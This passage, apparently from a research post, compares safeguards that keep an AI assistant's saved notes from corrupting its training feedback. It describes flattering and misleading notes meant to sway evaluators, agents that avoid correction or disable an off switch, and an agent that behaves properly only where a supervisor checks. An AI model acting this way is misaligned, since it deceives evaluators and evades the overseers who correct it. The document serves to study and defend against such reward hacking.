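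Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that combining optimisers with different timescales makes it harder to say what a system as a whole is optimising. Their proofs cover the update rule but not the choice of checkpoint. Farquhar and colleagues limited this kind of selection by choosing settings under which both of their methods worked, without tuning them to a specific score.

To measure whether a checkpoint's notes help, a developer has to run trials over several sessions and score them in a way that the notes can't influence. For the invoicing assistant, the developer could check whether a fixed set of invoices and credit notes exports correctly after 20 sessions, using files and tests that the assistant can't change. The developer could also compare checkpoints by rating individual drafts against a clean snapshot, as in training, but those ratings depend on the same predictions about usefulness,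 so they would miss notes that look good but never help.

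## Which other methods protect the feedback from saved notes?

Decoupled approval changes which note the evaluator rates, while other methods change how the agent values future outcomes, which outputs it learns from, or what gets saved to memory. These methods were not designed for persistent memory, so applying them to the invoicing assistant relies on their published definitions and on invented numbers.

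### Judging the future by today's standards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse current-reward-function optimisation. The agent still plans ahead, but it scores every step of a plan with the reward function in force when it makes the plan, even if the plan would change that function. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ the reward function's settings at that step, and $m$ the last step. At step $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise

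$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

For the invoicing assistant, the settings correspond to the store as the evaluator sees it, because the notes it reads can change its rating of the same work. In the earlier example, the accurate note got 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4. The next session's work then got 0.5 after the accurate note and 0.9 after the flattering one. If that work is scored during training with a snapshot of the store taken before the write, it gets 0.5 in both cases. The totals become $0.6 + 0.5\gamma$ and $0.4 + 0.5\gamma$, so the accurate note stays ahead by 0.2 for any $\gamma$.

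Unlike myopic optimisation, this method still gives a note credit for being useful. If the accurate note improves the next session's work enough to earn a score of 0.7 from an evaluator who has seen only the snapshot, the note's total rises to $0.6 + 0.7\gamma$.

Training therefore needs the feedback the evaluator would have given with the old store. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this query access to the reward function. They tested it in a gridworld where movable words define what earns reward. The designers wanted the agent to collect diamonds, but there were more rocks, so an ordinary agent learned to push the words around until rocks earned reward. A second agent kept separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, acted on the estimate for whichever object the words currently rewarded, and did not tamper. A developer can query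 a model evaluator again with a snapshot of the old store, but can't make a manager forget praise they have already read.

A snapshot doesn't help against the note "End every report with a confident confirmation". The evaluator's standards stay the same, but the report gives the evaluator false information about the work. Everitt and colleagues treat false input to the reward function as a separate problem. One remedy they discuss is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs, so that a false report earns no extra reward if the agent has registered that the export fails. The developer would need a reliable way to read those beliefs from the model.

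The analysis also assumes that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. A live store breaks this assumption because the manager and the agent's later sessions read the same notes. A separate copy for the evaluator comes closer to meeting the assumption.

### What a fixed evaluator cannot learn

A snapshot also keeps out legitimate changes. Suppose the firm adopts a new format for credit notes on Tuesday and records it in the store. An evaluator who still uses Monday's copy will mark the new format as a mistake.

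The developer could take a new snapshot at the start of every session. The agent's behaviour then depends on whether it plans for the change. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of the gridworld in which the initial reward function wrongly gives reward for rocks. The agent can change the settings itself, and visiting the user corrects them.

| Agent | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
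|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Current-function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Current-function, ignores later changes | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes avoids the user because a correction would make it collect diamonds later, which is a loss by its current standard. Such an assistant could write on Monday that the format is settled and needs no further review. An assistant that ignores later changes would have no reason to write that note. It would follow whichever rule was current, but it might build a lot of software around Monday's format and have to replace it when the rule changed.

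New snapshots also let in old flattery, so someone has to supply a clean store, as with decoupled approval.

Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that predicts what the reward function would have been if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the assistant, that policy might be to save only a plain list of changes to the software. The prediction would include the new format, since the firm would have adopted it anyway, but it could leave out a correction that the manager made only because of something the assistant did.

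Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a working system around a similar idea. It decides whether to learn from each new experience:

1. The system compares the observed reward with the reward its own model predicted. If they are close, it accepts the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
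3. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of long-run reward, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. It accepts the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this system did about as well on average as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws. The averages cover ten training runs per task. For the assistant, a rating of 0.9 when the model predicted 0.5 would trigger the check. The system would discard the session if learning from it led to more flattery, which scores lower under the frozen estimate.

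The estimate must start from data without reward hacking. Random behaviour supplied such data in the robot tasks because it rarely triggered the flaw. An assistant's early notes may already contain praise, so a developer would probably need reviewed sessions instead.

If the estimate of a policy's true value is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the system never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than $2\epsilon$, and any experience it accepts does at most $2\epsilon$ of harm. But when the firm changes its mind about the format, the estimate no longer reflects what the firm wants, so the guarantee weakens just when the assistant needs to learn.

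This conflict may be hard to avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system can change. Each definition either may allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

### Discarding some notes at random

Counterfactual oracles learn only from answers nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a design that hides a small random share of answers from everyone. An automatic system later compares each hidden answer with what happened. The reward is

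$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the true outcome and $S$ is a scoring rule such as the negative squared error, $-(F - o)^2$. $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. People can use the other answers, but the oracle gets no reward for them and so can't gain by manipulating its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would normally make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. For a published prediction to be correct, the network would have to predict 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. Because it learned only from hidden predictions, which nobody saw, it learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero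 on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

To apply the oracle's method to notes, a system would withhold a random 10% of them from the store, and the evaluator would rate only those. The assistant would write each note before it knows whether the note will be saved. Training would also have to give saved notes no credit for later ratings, just as the oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read.

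Decoupled approval also keeps the rated draft out of the store, but it saves another draft in the same session. In the earlier example of general praise, the accurate and flattering notes get average ratings of $1 + 10p$ and $10p$. If the system saves nothing in the sessions it rates, the ratings are 1 and 0. Discarding also helps when a note raises only the ratings of similar notes, because the first-session ratings are then 1 and 0, instead of the 1 and $10p$ under decoupled approval.

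This advantage soon fades because the other 90% of notes still enter the store. If the assistant flatters 1% of the time, a flattering note's average rating overtakes an accurate note's at the 13th write, compared with the 11th under decoupled approval. Discarding also yields only one rating every ten sessions and loses a tenth of the firm's useful notes. The developer could save each withheld note after it is rated, but that is rating before execution, which works only if the evaluator is quick enough.

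An automatic system checks the oracle's hidden answers, so no person has to read them. A note usually needs a reader to judge it, and its wording can persuade that reader even if the note is never saved. A program could check some claims, such as whether the export fails on credit notes, but not whether they were worth saving.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking another oracle the same question after hiding an answer, because people might read the replacement. Similarly, if the assistant finds no record of the failing export, it may write nearly the same note in the next session. The manager may then read the replacement in the live store before rating the withheld note.

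*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the oracle's safety by comparing the actual world with a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the counterfactual world affects the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the system hides answers only in its planning model, so users still receive every answer. An assistant could likewise save every note and learn from a simulation in which the note was never saved, but the developer would then need a good model of the evaluator.

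### Ignoring one route from note to rating

A saved note can raise later ratings by improving the work or by changing what the evaluator believes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding only the effects that don't pass through a chosen part of the world, which they call the delicate state. It is hard to say what values this state should have, and an agent that tries to influence it can easily do harm.

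Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar{a}$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy the agent is expected to follow afterwards, and $Z$ the delicate state. The objective is the total reward

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

in a simulation where everything except $Z$ responds to $a$, while $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar{a}$. For the assistant, $Z$ would be the evaluator's view of the store. The simulated assistant reads its new note and works accordingly, but the simulated evaluator sees the store as it would have been after a default note. The flattering note then gets no credit for the extra 0.4, and the accurate note keeps its credit for better work.

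The developer can choose the default in several ways:

| Default for the delicate state | What the simulated evaluator would see |
|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | A snapshot from before the write |
| Predict its usual development | A store that grows as such stores normally do |
| Simulate a trusted policy | The notes a plain, reliable note-taker would have written |

Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled choice. The simulation would also keep the evaluator up to date. If the trusted policy is a plain note-taker that would already have recorded the failing export, the assistant gets no credit for recording it again.

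Several earlier methods are special cases of this framework. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the delicate state fixed. In decoupled approval, the delicate state is the process that produces the reward, and the default action is another sample from the agent's own policy. If an assistant often flatters, its default action will therefore often be flattery too, which sampling from a trusted policy would avoid.

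The developer needs a causal model because the objective combines events that can't all happen in one real run. Suppose a note changes how the assistant repairs the export. The repair affects the rating directly, which should count. It also leads to new entries in the store, which the evaluator reads, and that should not count. A real run with the note produces both effects, and a run without it produces neither. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify such effects. A simulation can calculate them, and showing a real evaluator an old snapshot approximates them.

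The model also has to include every important route by which the agent's actions can affect its reward. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if its actions can affect its reward through that thing. If the manager reads a weekly summary that the assistant writes from its notes, and the developer leaves the summary out of the model, the assistant can still gain by flattering the manager in the summary. Blocking the evaluator's view of the store also doesn't remove credit for a note that recommends misleading reports.

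The method removes the agent's incentive to cause a certain change, but the agent can still exploit that change if it happens anyway. In one of the paper's examples, an agent could reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person into a river. The path-specific agent takes the longer route instead, but it uses the short one if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, an assistant trained this way would not write praise to influence the evaluator, but if the store already contained a note favouring reports that stress reliability, it could still learn to write such reports.

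Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on content recommendation, with simulated users who become more interested in whatever they see. In 100 runs, it slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Similarly, an honest record of ten successful repairs could make an evaluator too trusting, even if training never rewarded the assistant for that effect.

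### Letting an overseer block or edit notes

With a review gate, the agent drafts notes and an overseer can save, change or reject them. If the gate catches 90% of flattering notes, only a tenth as many are saved. As in the earlier example, this delays the point at which flattering notes get higher average ratings but doesn't prevent it.

The agent may learn to get around the gate. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action Markov decision process. This process extends the standard model with a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it covers an overseer who tests the agent elsewhere before deciding whether to intervene.

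They compare four learning algorithms. Three of them update the value of an action using the immediate reward and an estimate of what will follow:

- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value next. It ignores any edits.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the next action will come from the agent's policy, without edits. It ignores them too.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was really carried out next. It therefore learns to avoid situations where edits reduce its reward, but it ignores edits to its current action.

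The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and keeps those with high total reward. It can learn any behaviour that helps it avoid edits that lower its reward.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment where the agent chooses between a simulated task and the real one. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the task it didn't choose.

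The last column of the table follows from these rules. The behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
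| Evolution strategy | Real | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always behaved properly in both the real task and the simulation would earn 1.8 on average. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward. An assistant trained like the evolution strategy could write accurate notes in test sessions and flattering ones in real use. Choosing checkpoints by their total score is a similar search, so it could favour an assistant that has found a way past the gate.

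Ignoring edits can keep an agent from resisting interruption, but it also has a drawback. In another gridworld, an overseer could interrupt the agent unless it disabled an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In a third gridworld, drinking whisky made the agent's later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. An assistant that ignored edits would accept a manager's corrections, but it might also keep putting warnings at the end of long notes even if the software always cut the end off.

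The training records should also show the action that was carried out, because these algorithms learn about that action. If the manager replaces a flattering draft with an accurate note, any later success should count towards the accurate note. If the developer records only the draft, the gate becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning will learn to take it into account.

Edits can also prevent learning from converging. The appendix of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes a rule that changes an action only when the agent is certain to choose it. Under Empirical Sarsa, the action looks best until the agent always chooses it. The edits then make it look bad, so no stable policy exists. An overseer who starts checking only once the assistant has become predictable could cause a similar cycle.

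The candidate procedure for notes uses policy gradients, which Langlois and Everitt don't analyse. The gate would affect only the saved draft, while training would use the evaluator's rating of the other draft, so the assistant would gain nothing by getting past the gate. But if the developer lowered the rating of every draft that failed review, training would favour flattery the reviewer missed, just as training in REALab favoured tampering the detector missed.

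A reviewer may also miss notes that look harmless. Liang and colleagues asked agents to prioritise speed on one small chore, and only 32 of the 575 resulting notes limited the request to that task. An editor could add the missing limit, but that would not stop agents from applying the instruction too broadly when they read it. When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received the full transcript of a harmless chore instead of a note, with the original limits intact, they still took unsafe actions in 10 to 60% of later high-stakes runs, compared with less than 1% without memory.

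### Hiding the store from the evaluator

The simplest protection is to hide the saved notes from the evaluator when it rates the assistant's work. Praise in the notes then can't affect the rating directly. However, the assistant could still copy the praise into its report, and a note recommending confident confirmations would still lead to misleading reports. The evaluator also has to read a note to rate it, so only the other notes can be hidden in that case.

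Hiding the store also removes useful context. Suppose the assistant reports that it has repaired the export, and the store contains an old note that the export used to fail on credit notes. An evaluator who reads that note tests a credit note and rates a sound repair 0.8 and a faulty one 0.2. Without the note, the evaluator tests only ordinary invoices and rates both repairs 0.8. Hiding the store does more damage here than general praise that adds 0.1 to both ratings, because the praise would preserve the 0.6 difference and decoupled approval could handle it.

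The developer could instead show the evaluator only test results, instructions from the firm's staff, and records that the assistant can't edit. This gives the evaluator some context without relying on the assistant's description of its own work. The overseer still needs to see the whole store, because they can't correct notes they don't know about.

### How the methods compare

A developer could combine these methods, for example by using decoupled approval to train the assistant, a review gate to keep its early notes out of the store, and a clean snapshot to inform the evaluator. The table assumes that decoupled approval and random discarding both use myopic optimisation.

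| Method | Evaluator | Overseer | Agent in later sessions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Keeps ratings in the right order if a note shifts them all equally | Removes credit for notes that reduce checking | Removes credit for notes that lead to misleading work | Fails when saved notes favour similar notes, unless the evaluator has a clean store |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Removes credit for changing the evaluator's standards | Helps if training also judges the future by the overseer's current level of checking | Still rewards notes that lead to misleading work | Uses outdated standards, or lets in old flattery with each update |
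| Random discarding | Stops a note from affecting its own rating through the store | Removes credit for notes that reduce checking | Removes credit for notes that lead to misleading work | Loses useful notes, gives few ratings and leaves old notes in place |
| Path-specific objectives | Remove credit for changing the evaluator's view of the store | Help if the causal model also blocks the route through the overseer | Still reward misleading work unless the model blocks that route too | Need a good causal model and don't prevent side effects |
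| Review gate | Keeps out the misleading notes that the reviewer catches | Lets the overseer stop a note, but the note may persuade them | Keeps out the harmful instructions that the reviewer catches | Misses notes that look harmless, and some agents learn to avoid it |
| Hiding the store | Stops notes from affecting ratings directly | No protection | No protection | Removes context that the evaluator needs |
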